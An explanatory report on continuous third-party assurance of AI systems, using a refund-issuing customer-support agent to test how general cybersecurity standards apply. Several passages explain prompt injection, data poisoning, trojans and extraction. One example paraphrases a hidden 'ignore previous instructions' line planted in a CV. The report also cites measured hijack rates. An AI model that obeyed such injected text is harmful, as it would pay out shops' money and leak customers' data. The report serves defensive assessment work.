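# Independent continuous assurance of AI systems against cybersecurity standards

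## What independent continuous assurance is, and why a yearly certificate fits AI badly

Independent continuous assurance of an AI system means that someone other than its developer checks repeatedly, as the system changes, whether it still meets stated security requirements. Most of the vocabulary comes from product certification and financial auditing, where assessors examine goods or accounts for outsiders who cannot do so themselves. AI systems fit that tradition awkwardly because they change faster than assessors usually return, and because nobody can read one through the way a reviewer reads source code.

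Suppose a software company, the vendor, builds and runs a customer-support agent around a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. The vendor rents the model from a supplier. Online shops subscribe to the agent, which reads customers' messages, searches the shop's help pages, looks up orders and can issue refunds. A shop that switches it on gives another company's software access to its customers' addresses and its own money. The shop will want to know whether someone competent has checked the agent, and whether the check still holds after last week's update.

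### The vocabulary

Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system meets stated requirements. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly defines it as "grounds for justified confidence" in a security or privacy claim. *AI Security Assurance* (Shukla, Wen and Katt, 2025) extends the term to ethical requirements, which makes it harder to say what evidence would be sufficient. Security requirements mostly concern controls, which are technical or organisational measures meant to reduce a security risk, such as a cap on refunds or a rule that two engineers approve every release.

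ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for the field, supplies most of the other terms. Conformity assessment is the process of determining whether a system or organisation meets specified requirements. An audit is one way of doing this: the auditor gathers information about the system or organisation and judges objectively how far it meets requirements set beforehand. Researchers use the word "audit" differently, however. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) reserve it for a check of outcomes, mostly after deployment. They treat an audit as one large part of assurance, which also examines how people built the system and continues throughout its life. They acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for the whole process.

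A successful assessment can end in either of two documents. A certificate is a formal statement by a certification body that a defined object meets a defined standard. An attestation report is longer. In it an independent examiner, usually an accounting firm, gives an opinion on a company's own description of its controls, often with the tests and the exceptions listed, so that readers can judge for themselves how much an exception matters. (ISO/IEC uses "attestation" more broadly, for issuing any statement that an object has met its requirements, and on that usage a certificate is an attestation too.)

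Accreditation is formal recognition that an assessor is competent and impartial for a given kind of assessment. For AI, the kind of assessment matters, because accreditation to certify office security procedures doesn't show that a firm can test a language model by attacking it.

Assessments also have standard names that depend on who does them. If the vendor's own security team examines the support agent, or a consultant does so under the vendor's control, that is first-party assessment. If a shop examines the agent before subscribing, that is second-party assessment, because the shop has a user's interest in the product. ISO/IEC places consumer groups and consumer-protection regulators in this category too. Third-party assessment requires a body that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product.

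Kim and colleagues define a third party more loosely than ISO/IEC does, as anyone external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Under that definition, the vendor's internal audit department might qualify. The ISO/IEC sense is safer, so an assessor here is a person or body independent of the developer and the operator that examines the evidence and reaches a conclusion. Kim and colleagues prefer outsiders because they have less reason to favor the product, but note that outsiders may not get access to critical data.

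### Monitoring, repeated testing and a maintained conclusion

People use "continuous" for at least three activities, and much confusion follows from treating them as one.

Monitoring is the operator's work, so the vendor logs every refund the agent issues and raises an alarm when the number jumps. NIST's *information security continuous monitoring (ISCM)* entry describes this as maintaining awareness of vulnerabilities and threats to support the organisation's own risk decisions. "Continuous" here means only often enough for those decisions. NIST (2011) used the same wording in guidance for US federal agencies.

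The assessor tests the agent repeatedly, for example by sending it a fresh batch of attacks each month and recording how many succeed. ISO/IEC calls this surveillance, meaning the systematic repetition of assessment activities as a basis for keeping a statement of conformity valid.

A maintained conclusion is a published statement that changes when the evidence does. If the monthly attacks begin to succeed, the certification body suspends or withdraws the certificate, and a shop that looks up the product sees the new status that day. A conclusion's scope is the components, versions, uses and threats it covers, and ISO/IEC allows a suspension to apply to only part of that scope. The certificate might then stay in force for answering questions but no longer cover the refund function.

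Any of these can exist without the others. A vendor can monitor its logs constantly while holding a certificate that nobody has reviewed since last spring. An assessor can test monthly but send the results only to the vendor, so the shop learns nothing from them. Continuous assurance also requires a conclusion that is kept current as evidence arrives, both on a schedule and after defined events. Assurance can be continuous without being independent. Even ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), a European specification for automated auditing, includes a path on which providers assess themselves.

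### The parts of an AI system and the attacks on them

The model is only one component of the support agent. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI, also count the data, the processes for training, testing and deploying the model, and the surrounding software, including any private data and tools within the model's reach. For the support agent the list looks like this:

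| Part | In the support agent | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The learned numbers that determine how the model responds | Retraining, by the supplier or the vendor |
| Training data | Text the supplier collected, plus past support conversations the vendor added | Each new round of training |
| Instructions | The standing text (the "system prompt") that the vendor puts ahead of every conversation, with the refund rules in it | An edit, which takes minutes |
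| Retrieval sources | Help pages and order records that the agent searches and copies into the model's input | Shop staff and customers, all day long |
| Tools | Functions the agent can call: find an order, issue a refund, send an email | A new connection to another program |
| Hosting | The servers, accounts, keys and networks underneath | Patches and configuration changes |

Different attacks target the parts of the system in different rows of the table. In prompt injection, an attacker places text in the model's input to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. In data poisoning, an attacker who controls part of the training data uses it to plant a fault or a hidden behaviour. In extraction, an attacker queries the model until its answers reveal pieces of the training data, or enough about the model's design and weights to help copy it. In weight theft, an intruder or a dishonest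 employee copies the file that holds the weights.

Theft of weights is the most familiar of the four to a security department, because the weights are a valuable computer file that access rules, encryption and logging can protect like any other. *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* (Polemi and Praça, 2023), written for the EU's cybersecurity agency, makes the general point that AI systems sit inside ordinary IT infrastructure, so they need ordinary security practices first and AI-specific practices on top.

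In a 2025 presentation, Vassilev said an attacker can induce failures by poisoning as little as about 0.001% of the data, or one item in 100,000. At that rate, a vendor could carefully read a thousand of its training conversations and very probably miss all the poisoned ones.

Prompt injection fits older security thinking worse than any other attack. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C describes a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. The recruiter supplied the CV as data, but the model may follow the hidden line as an instruction. The support agent has the same weakness wherever it reads text that strangers wrote, including the comment box on a returns form.

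Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries fix SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart, so the database engine can never interpret the typed text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whatever its source. David C therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix the vulnerability, and advises designers to limit what the model can do if an attack succeeds. In his worst case, the attacker gains direct use of every tool the model can call.

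No one knows how to build a support agent that is immune to prompt injection, so an assessor cannot credibly certify that this one is. A defensible requirement has to cover how often attacks succeed and how much damage a successful attack can do. The potential damage increases sharply on the day the vendor connects the refund tool, even if the model stays the same.

### Why evidence about an AI system ages

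A certificate records what an assessor found at a particular time. According to Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing*, security teams therefore usually rely on documents that describe how a system worked months ago, even though it has since been retrained and its data pipelines and configuration have changed.

Suppose the vendor releases a new version of the support agent every two weeks. A one-year certificate then spans 26 versions. If the assessor tested only the version that was live on the day the certificate began, that version serves customers for two weeks, and shops rely on 25 versions the assessor has never seen for the other 50.

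Most of those releases will be harmless, but the small risk from each one accumulates. Suppose, for illustration, that each release has a 2% chance of weakening some control on which the certificate rests, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the 25 does so is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%. At 1% per release it is still 22%. The true rate for any real product has to be measured, and a vendor with good release tests might get it far lower, but readers can't learn the rate from a yearly certificate.

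The count of 26 is also too low, since it includes only the vendor's own releases. The model supplier may update the model without changing its name. Shop staff rewrite the help pages the agent reads, which changes what it does. Customers start writing in a new language. Attackers also publish better methods, so evidence from last year's attacks loses value even if the agent has not changed.

The weights of most commercial language models stay fixed between releases. Shukla and colleagues attribute the difficulty to models that "constantly evolve and improve", which is somewhat misleading for a product like this one. The product changes when someone retrains the model, edits its instructions or adds a tool. An assessor can use any of these identifiable acts as a trigger, meaning a date or event that starts a new assessment. Changes in what customers and attackers type are not announced, so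 someone has to monitor the inputs to detect them.

Ordinary software ships every two weeks too, and certification has survived, partly because many certificates cover how an organisation works, which changes slowly, rather than individual versions. Such a certificate stays valid when a new version is released. But how well it indicates that the agent customers use is secure depends on how reliably good procedures produce secure systems, and the evidence on this link is limited. Kim and colleagues' framework examines both process and outcomes, but they say they rely on the link as a widely accepted premise and do not try to establish it.

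Changes to ordinary software are also easier to contain than changes to an AI model. A programmer who alters the refund page can show which lines changed and argue that the login code works as it did before. Retraining can change all of a model's weights at once, and nobody can tell from the new weights which behaviours changed.

### Why inspection stays incomplete

Reviewers cannot read a model's weights to learn what it will do, whether they are examining one version or comparing two. In ordinary source code, a reviewer can look up how the program handles a given condition, such as a refund request. A model's weights are a very long list of numbers, and no line in it contains the refund rule. Shukla and colleagues note that this opacity makes it harder for developers and auditors to detect attacks and errors.

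So the assessor tests the system, but tests cover only some inputs. A 50-word customer message drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words can take 10,000⁵⁰ forms, or 1 followed by 200 zeros. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still far too many to test. A pollster can survey a small share of voters because the sample resembles the whole electorate. A sample of ordinary customer messages does not resemble what an attacker writes, and an attacker will keep rewording a message until one version gets through.

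Testing can miss a trojan, which Vassilev and colleagues define as a malicious change to a model that may appear harmless until a signal from the attacker sets it off. The signal must be rare in normal use for the attack to work, so a test set that resembles normal use will almost never contain it. The agent could pass ten thousand such tests with the trojan in place. A clean result therefore supports a claim about the attacks the assessor tried and close relatives of them, but gives much weaker support to any claim about attacks in general.

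### Who relies on the result

Different readers use the same assessment to make different decisions. The shop decides whether to subscribe, which customer records to connect and whether to leave refunds switched on, so it needs to know about the version running now. A regulator decides whether a product may stay on the market and whether to open an investigation, so it needs evidence that maps to specific legal requirements. An insurer decides whether to cover the vendor, at what premium and with which exclusions, so a figure for how often attacks succeed and how much a successful attack costs is more useful to it than a pass alone.

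Boards of directors decide whether to release a system, hold it back or pay for repairs, and they are starting to read auditors' reports regularly. Under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, a board committee at each company evaluates what auditors find (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The six signatory companies have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

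According to ISO/IEC, a statement of conformity does not by itself provide contractual or other legal guarantees. A shop that wants the vendor to reimburse it when the agent refunds a fraudster has to put that in their contract.

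## Deciding what is to be assured

When a vendor asks an assessor to "check the support agent", the request could mean reading the vendor's security policies, inspecting the servers, attacking the language model or trying to trick the finished product into paying out money. Each job needs different skills and produces different evidence, so the vendor and the assessor have to agree on the scope in writing before testing starts.

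### Four possible objects of assessment

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report by European standards bodies, adopts ISO/IEC's definition of an object of conformity assessment as anything to which specified requirements apply, including products, processes, organisations, data and claims. For AI security, the four useful choices are the organisation that builds or runs the system, the environment that hosts it, the model, and the deployed system that customers use.

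AI companies' best-known certificates concern the organisation and the hosting. According to OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page, its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers the management system behind its API (the interface through which other companies' software calls its models) and two ChatGPT services. Its SOC 2 attestation report covers controls on security, availability, confidentiality and privacy. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists which of three such audit programmes cover each of eight enterprise products. One of these products, Presence, is a platform for running customer-facing agents much like the one in this example, and two of the programmes cover it. That should reassure a shop worried about outsiders getting at its stored order records, but none of the three programmes measures how often a customer can talk an agent into a refund.

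A well-run company with secure servers can still be compromised by prompt injection, because the attack arrives as an ordinary message through the customer message channel.

Testing the model addresses the shop's concern more directly, but the same model can be safe in one product and easy to hijack in another. VentureBeat took figures from the system card (the technical document a developer publishes with a model) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts at prompt injection failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reported that attackers hijacked a browser agent in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The 0.5% figure does not apply to a vendor's product that runs the model without those safeguards.

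The European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), written about the draft law, treats the deployed system as the thing to be assured. A model alone is not a system, and the cybersecurity requirement applies to the whole system. A provider can therefore make up for a weak model with other measures, though the report warns that this may not be feasible for some high-risk systems. The adopted Act has separate cybersecurity provisions for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models, as Nolte, Rateike and Finck explain in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

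A pass for the deployed system doesn't show that the other objects are secure either. The agent might withstand every attack typed into its chat window, while an intruder with an administrator's stolen password could still get the whole order database. A shop should ask for an assessment of the deployed system first, because that system can lose the shop money. It also needs some evidence about the organisation, because without reliable release procedures nobody can be sure that the version running is the one that was tested.

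### Drawing the boundary

The support agent handles 1,000,000 conversations a month and can issue refunds of up to $200. The shops most fear two outcomes, an unauthorised refund and a disclosure of private data. The assessor traces these back to every part of the system that could cause them and draws the boundary around those parts. The scope also records the assessor's assumptions about anything outside the boundary, such as the company that processes payments.

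The scope next lists the components with their versions and settings. Settings can affect security. In the tests of Opus 4.8 with safeguards on, for example, switching off the model's extended thinking reduced the hijack rate from 0.5% to zero. Text such as help pages and customers' tickets changes constantly, so nobody can fix a version for it. The scope instead records who can write to each source, and the assessor treats anything a stranger can write as potentially hostile.

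*Recital 76* of the EU AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces online, gives a short list of assets: training data, trained models, the system's other digital assets and the underlying infrastructure. The vendor adds money and customer records to this list.

A description of an attacker has to state what the attacker controls, sees and knows. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example. It reports a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models with text planted in emails, files and web pages. Each attacker controlled a fixed portion of one of these sources, saw the conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call to aim for. Real attackers usually know less, so the researchers treat their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But an angry customer can keep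 writing to a support agent for an hour, so the vendor's scope has to include an attacker who gets many turns.

The last decision is which uses to exclude. A use can go untested only if the software blocks it. For example, a vendor might want to exclude images, but customers attach photographs of receipts, and an attacker can hide instructions in one. Unless the agent rejects images, the assessor has to test how it handles them.

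| Item | Entry in the support agent's scope |
|---|---|
| Versions and settings | The supplier's dated model version; release numbers for the system prompt, input filter and tool definitions; safeguards on |
| Text sources | Tickets and attachments (anyone can write these), order records (customers can add comments), help pages (shop staff only) |
| Tools | Find an order, refund up to $200, send an email |
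| Assets | Shops' money, customers' records, each shop's documents, the vendor's access keys |
| Attackers | A customer with unlimited turns; an outsider who plants text in a document that an honest customer forwards |
| Excluded | Voice calls, tools that a shop connects itself, dishonest staff at the vendor or supplier |
| Assumed | The payment company pays only refunds that the refund tool issues; the supplier serves the model version named above |

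### Checking the list against threat catalogues

A vendor that lists threats from memory will forget some, so it should compare its list with public catalogues such as MITRE ATLAS, which the US non-profit MITRE maintains. ATLAS sorts attacks on AI by tactic (the attacker's goal at each stage of the attack) and technique (how the attacker pursues it), and includes mitigations and case studies. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced a maturity rating for each technique, so an assessor can distinguish attacks that have worked only in research from those with stronger evidence.

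ATLAS grew from 66 techniques in September 2025 to 84 by November, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, and MITRE has since moved to monthly releases (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*). A claim that a system was "tested against ATLAS" therefore means little without a release number. Cunningham and Dotter also describe playbooks for imitating attacks, starting with prompt injection against organisations' chatbots, which is close to what the assessor of the support agent needs.

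OWASP, an open community of security practitioners, publishes shorter lists of ten risks each. In August, OWASP (2026) released the current list for applications built on language models. Prompt injection comes first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or autonomy than its task requires. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) presented the list for agents in December 2025. The language model list treats the model as a component and the agent list treats it as an actor, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a summary by the security company Invicti (2026). Assuring the support agent requires both lists. From the agent list, goal hijacking, tool misuse and abuse of privileges plainly apply to it, but insecure communication between agents does not, as long as the vendor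 runs only one agent.

The order of the entries is a poor guide to the risks of a particular product. Invicti reports that the 2026 ranking was weighted three-quarters on a vote of practitioners and one-quarter on a collection of 7,714 incidents. On the incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. The list's compilers think this is because defenders have worked hard on it. It may also be because public vulnerability databases, where the incidents come from, seldom record an attack on one company's own agent. The assessor should consider all ten entries and record a reason for leaving any out.

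Some entries affect the system's design as well as its tests. SC Media reports that OWASP advises against relying on hidden context, such as the system prompt, as the only control on what a model may do. The $200 limit therefore belongs in the refund tool's code, where a prompt cannot override it. OWASP also warns that in systems shared by several customers, attackers may be able to infer what is in other customers' documents, so "disclosure" has to include one shop's files leaking to another shop's customers.

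### Writing claims that evidence could refute

The support agent's main claim is that, for a defined set of attacks, fewer than one in 1,000 prompt injection attempts lead to an unauthorised refund or disclosure, at 95% confidence. The claim holds only if the upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the test results, is below 0.1%, so a hundred attempts without a successful attack would be far too few to support it. A vaguer claim, such as "The agent is resistant to prompt injection", would be useless because the vendor could call any successful attack an exception.

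Most of the words in this claim need definitions, because different definitions can change the result severalfold. Dziemian and colleagues recorded 8,648 successful attacks in 271,588 attempts, a rate of 3.2%. Participants asked the judges to score only 67,634 of those attempts, and counting only these raises the rate to 12.8%. For the support agent, an attempt is one whole conversation in which the attacker's text reaches the model. Counting each message as an attempt would make the agent look more secure than it is, because an attacker who needed ten messages to get a refund would count as one success in ten attempts.

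The definition of a successful attack needs the same care. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final reply also concealed it. A shop loses the money whether or not the agent conceals the refund, so here a success is any refund in the payment log that the shop's written rules do not allow. A disclosure is any case in which another person's data or another shop's documents reach the attacker, in a reply or through the email tool. The assessor fixes the attack set before testing, by catalogue entry and release, because a vendor that chose the attacks could pick ones the agent already blocks.

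The claim is hard to meet. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition, succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, five times the limit. Newer models are more robust and the attacks differ, but the vendor will probably need controls around the model to meet the limit.

It also guarantees less than it seems to. Suppose one conversation in 200 contains an attempt, which makes 5,000 attempts a month. At the limit of 0.1%, five would succeed, costing at most $1,000 if all of them are refunds. But the 0.1% is an average over the attack set, and real attackers reuse whatever works. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. If all 5,000 attempts used a wording that works half the time, the shops would lose up to $500,000.

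The vendor therefore needs a second kind of claim, about limits that hold whatever the model does. It might claim, for example, that the refund tool rejects any request above $200, and that no customer account receives more than two refunds a month without a person's approval. One counterexample refutes such a claim, and an assessor can check most of it by reading ordinary code. Neither kind of claim covers cases where the agent misreads the rules and wrongly refunds a customer who wasn't attacking the system. The shops would need a separate claim for those.

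### What the vendor can say about a rented model

Suppliers leave much of this work to their customers. AWS secures the infrastructure of its service that rents out models, and its *Prompt injection security* page says that preventing prompt injection "lies with the customer". This division is partly sensible, since only the vendor and its shops know which refunds are authorised. But the task is harder than AWS's comparison with preventing SQL injection suggests, because, as David C pointed out, language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query.

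The vendor can make claims about the agent it has tested, with this version of the model. It has no evidence of its own that the training data had not been poisoned, or that the weights contain no trojan and have not been stolen. On those points it can only pass on what the supplier's assessors concluded, along with the limits of their work.

Those limits are easy to miss. A supplier's report may cover a different service or be old. Anthropic, for example, lists the certifications for its commercial products separately from those for its consumer products. At one point, the most recent SOC 2 report OpenAI listed covered January to June 2025. A shop making its decision in November 2025 would have had no audit evidence for July through October.

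Suppliers' own attack figures are hard to combine. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reported a robustness score (higher is better) for known attacks on one kind of connection. Anthropic reports attack success rates (lower is better) for several settings.

The vendor's contract with the supplier has to fill the gaps. The vendor should ask for a fixed, dated model version, and for notice before the supplier changes or retires that version or alters its own safeguards. The vendor also needs prompt warning of security incidents, full audit reports including the exceptions, and permission for the assessor to attack the agent without the supplier suspending the account. If the supplier refuses to keep the version fixed, the vendor can claim only that the agent met the limit on the dates of the tests.

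### Scopes that go wrong

A scope can be accurate and still too narrow to matter. Suppose the assessor tests the agent only on questions about help pages, with the refund and email tools switched off. The agent passes, and the vendor puts "independently tested against prompt injection" on its website. The claim is true, but the test didn't cover attacks that could lose a shop money.

The written scope should list each tool the product can use, with its limits, so that a reader can see which tools the certificate covers. If the scope describes the product only as "a customer-support agent", the vendor can later add a tool that issues gift cards, and the certificate will appear to cover it.

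Some scopes name no model version. Carahsoft's *TX RAMP Level 2 Certification Claude*, a Texas cloud-security certificate granted in April 2026, describes the certified service as access to "Anthropic's Claude large language models". That is reasonable for a certificate about hosting, which can stay the same when the model changes. A claim about prompt injection needs to name the version, because a certificate for "an agent built on Claude" would apply equally to models with different attack success rates. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for its successor, Opus 5.

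## Choosing among general cybersecurity standards

A shop's security team will probably ask the vendor for an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 report before it asks anything about AI. Buyers already know these general standards, as well as the NIST SP 800-53 catalogue, Common Criteria and IEC 62443. All five were designed for conventional computer systems. They are still useful for the support agent, because most of it is conventional, but an assessor who relies on them alone will learn little about how the model behaves under attack.

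### Standards for organisations and services

ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for an information security management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to find and treat its security risks. An auditor from a certification body first reads the documents, then checks on site that people follow them. According to Control Institute's *Audit Criteria*, the auditor compares the evidence with clauses 4 to 10 of the standard and the controls the organisation has selected from its reference list, Annex A. The 2022 edition lists 93 controls, and the organisation must justify any it leaves out.

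The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year. The support agent would go through 78 versions in that time, all under the same certificate, because the certificate covers the vendor's procedures.

A bigger limitation is that the vendor itself decides how much risk to accept. It could enter prompt injection in its risk register, have the responsible manager accept the risk, and keep its certificate. An auditor can challenge a careless decision, but the standard sets no maximum attack success rate.

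SOC 2 is an attestation examination under rules from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), and only licensed accountants can issue the report. A Type 1 report gives an opinion on whether the company's controls were suitably designed as of one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, which Scytale's *SOC 2 Report Examples* puts at three to twelve months. The report has no formal expiry date, but buyers commonly ask for a new report every year. Vendors often cover the gap between reports with a "bridge letter", in which the vendor's management, not the auditor, states that nothing important has changed.

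Every SOC 2 examination covers security, while availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy are optional, as Control Institute's *Availability Criteria (A1)* explains. Processing integrity, which concerns whether a system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised, is the closest category to the shops' fear of unauthorised refunds, so a shop should check whether the vendor included it. OpenAI's SOC 2 report, for example, omits it but covers the other four categories.

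Unlike an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, a Type 2 report also lists the auditor's tests and their results. According to A-LIGN's *A Guide to SOC 2 Reporting*, most customers read only the opinion, the scope, the general descriptions of controls and any exceptions. A shop that reads this way could easily miss that no control in the report concerns the agent's tools.

Audit sampling is also a problem. For a control that operates many times a day, auditors commonly examine a few dozen instances. That works when the control behaves fairly consistently, but it would rarely catch a rare successful attack. At the highest rate allowed by the support agent's main claim, five attacks succeed each month, or 60 a year among 12 million conversations. An auditor who sampled 60 of those conversations at random would have about a 0.02–0.03% chance of seeing a successful attack. The assessor has to attack the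 agent deliberately, and a SOC 2 examination doesn't require that.

Quality also varies between firms. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that firms are doing more SOC 2 engagements, and that the reviewers who check the firms' work need to watch for the resulting risks.

NIST SP 800-53 is a catalogue of more than 1,000 controls and control enhancements in 20 families, which US federal agencies use to secure their systems. A companion guide explains how to assess each control by examining documents, interviewing staff and running tests. An assessor writes a report, and a senior agency official decides whether to authorise the system and on what terms. NIST does not issue certificates. FedRAMP applies the same catalogue to cloud services. For a private vendor, the catalogue's main advantage is its detail. For example, a control that limits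 each account to the rights its task requires is easier to test than a general instruction to manage access.

### Standards for products and industrial systems

Common Criteria comes closer to testing the product a customer buys. The developer writes a "security target", which describes the product, the threats to it and the security functions it claims to provide. A licensed laboratory examines the product's design and tries to break its security, and a certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. Vendors have been able to use the EU's version, the EUCC, since 27 February 2025. The European Commission's *EU cybersecurity certification framework* describes the EUCC as voluntary and lists the products it covers, including firewalls, routers, operating systems, databases and smart cards. EUCC certificates last at most five years.

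The laboratory rates the difficulty of an attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires. A product passes if it resists every attack the laboratory can find up to the chosen level of difficulty. It can pass with known residual weaknesses that only more difficult attacks could exploit.

Prompt injection ranks near the bottom of this scale of difficulty, because a customer with no training or equipment may get an unauthorised refund in an afternoon. If the security target claimed that the model resists prompt injection, one such success would be enough for the agent to fail. The vendor could avoid this by claiming only that the refund tool rejects requests above $200. The agent might then earn a certificate, but it would cover a few hundred lines of ordinary code and not the language model.

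IEC 62443 is a family of standards for industrial automation, such as the controllers in a power station or a chemical plant. Different parts apply to the plant's owner, its service providers, the complete control system, the components and how manufacturers develop them. Certification bodies issue certificates under several schemes, and the validity period depends on the scheme. The standards would matter for an AI system that adjusts valves, but not for a support agent for online shops.

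Two of their ideas are worth borrowing anyway. Engineers divide a plant into zones with similar security needs and control every connection between them. The support agent's vendor could put the model in a low-trust zone and the refund tool in a stricter one, and let only an order number and an amount pass between them. Plant owners also often have equipment they can't patch, because a patch may require stopping production or the manufacturer may no longer exist. They protect it with compensating measures, which is roughly what David C recommended for language models.

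### Controls that carry over

Access control requirements apply to AI systems with little change. The vendor restricts who can edit the system prompt, and the supplier restricts who can copy the weights. The agent also needs its own account, with as few rights as possible. Most importantly, the order tool should take the customer's identity from the login session and return only that customer's orders, so that an attacker gains nothing by persuading the model to ask for someone else's. If the tool checks only that a request came from the agent, a hijacked agent can look up any customer's order.

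Logging requirements also apply to AI systems, although the vendor has to record more than usual. A useful log entry contains the text the model received, including any retrieved help pages, the version numbers, and every tool call. An investigator can then find the message that preceded a bad refund. The log won't show why the model complied, and if asked afterwards, the model may give a plausible but wrong explanation. Because the logs contain customers' private messages, they also need access restrictions and deletion dates.

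ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 cover the rented model reasonably well under supplier management, which deals with outside companies that a service depends on. SOC 2 reports often use the "carve-out" method, which leaves the supplier's controls out of the examination and lists the controls the vendor expects the supplier to have. A shop that receives a carve-out report for the support agent should therefore also ask for the model supplier's report and check that it includes the controls the vendor listed.

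### Controls that strain

Vulnerability patching works for flaws that have a name, a fix and a way to confirm the fix. An auditor can check how quickly the company dealt with each known flaw. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* says the 2022 guidance emphasises identifying, testing, approving and verifying patches.

No patch removes a model's general susceptibility to prompt injection, though filters and further training may lower the success rate of attacks. The vendor could therefore install every server patch within a week, get a clean result for this control and still run an agent that strangers can hijack. Its risk register should list prompt injection as an open weakness, with a measured success rate, a named owner, limits on the damage and a date for the next test. General standards permit such an entry, but they don't set an acceptable success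 rate.

Input validation has a similar problem. NIST SP 800-53 recommends checking that inputs match a defined format and content, and screening them before they reach an interpreter that might run them as commands. This works well for the refund tool, which can require a valid order number and an amount between $0 and $200. But nobody can define a valid customer message. "Forget what I said before and refund the other order" might come from an attacker or from a customer who picked the wrong order.

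The vendor can use a classifier to guess which messages are attacks, but it will make mistakes. Of the support agent's 1,000,000 monthly conversations, 5,000 contain an attack. A classifier that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest conversations would flag 4,750 of the conversations with attacks, miss 250, and flag 9,950 honest ones. About two-thirds of the flagged customers would have done nothing wrong. An auditor who only confirms that an input filter exists will not learn any of these figures.

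Change management usually means that someone requests a change, a second person reviews and tests it, and a manager approves it. Wolf & Company stresses that nobody should test or approve their own work. The vendor should apply this to its system prompt and tools, because otherwise an engineer acting alone could remove a refund rule. But a reviewer can't reliably predict the effects of a one-sentence prompt edit by reading it, so a second person's approval provides less protection than it would for ordinary code. The reviewer needs results from attack tests on the edited version.

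Some changes never enter the change-request process, such as a shop's edits to its help pages or the supplier's updates to the model. An auditor who selects 25 change requests and finds them all in order has not examined either kind of change.

### Revisions to SOC 2 and the EU Cybersecurity Act

Accountants currently use SOC 2 criteria from 2017 with guidance that AICPA revised in 2022, as Tevora notes. In October 2026 AICPA proposed a replacement. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the draft adds "points of focus" on prompt manipulation, data poisoning, model monitoring, training data management, AI governance, disclosure of AI-generated outputs and the risks of automated decisions.

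Whether companies must meet these additions matters more than how many there are. Under the current rules, points of focus help an auditor apply a criterion, and a company doesn't have to meet each one separately. Wolf & Company overstates their status by calling the 2022 points new control requirements. If the new points have the same status, a vendor will find it harder to ignore prompt injection, but the auditor still won't have a required number of test attacks or a maximum success rate.

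The AICPA is accepting comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the criteria, they will apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, although companies may adopt them earlier. A vendor that waits for that date and chooses a twelve-month period starting in January 2028 will get its first report under the new criteria in early 2029.

In November, O'Bannon (2026) reported in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* that AICPA has also proposed changes to the criteria for how a company describes its system. The auditor's opinion applies only to the system as described, so the description of the support agent has to include the refund tool.

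In Europe, the 2019 Cybersecurity Act created a framework for EU-wide certification. The first scheme adopted under it, the EUCC, was not available to vendors until more than five years after the Act. In December 2024, the Council of the European Union asked for a leaner and faster way of developing schemes. The European Commission's *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), a January proposal to replace the Act, describes the framework's implementation as "stalled". Under the proposal, certification would stay voluntary, but a new kind of scheme could certify an organisation's overall "cyber posture", starting with organisations covered by the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive.

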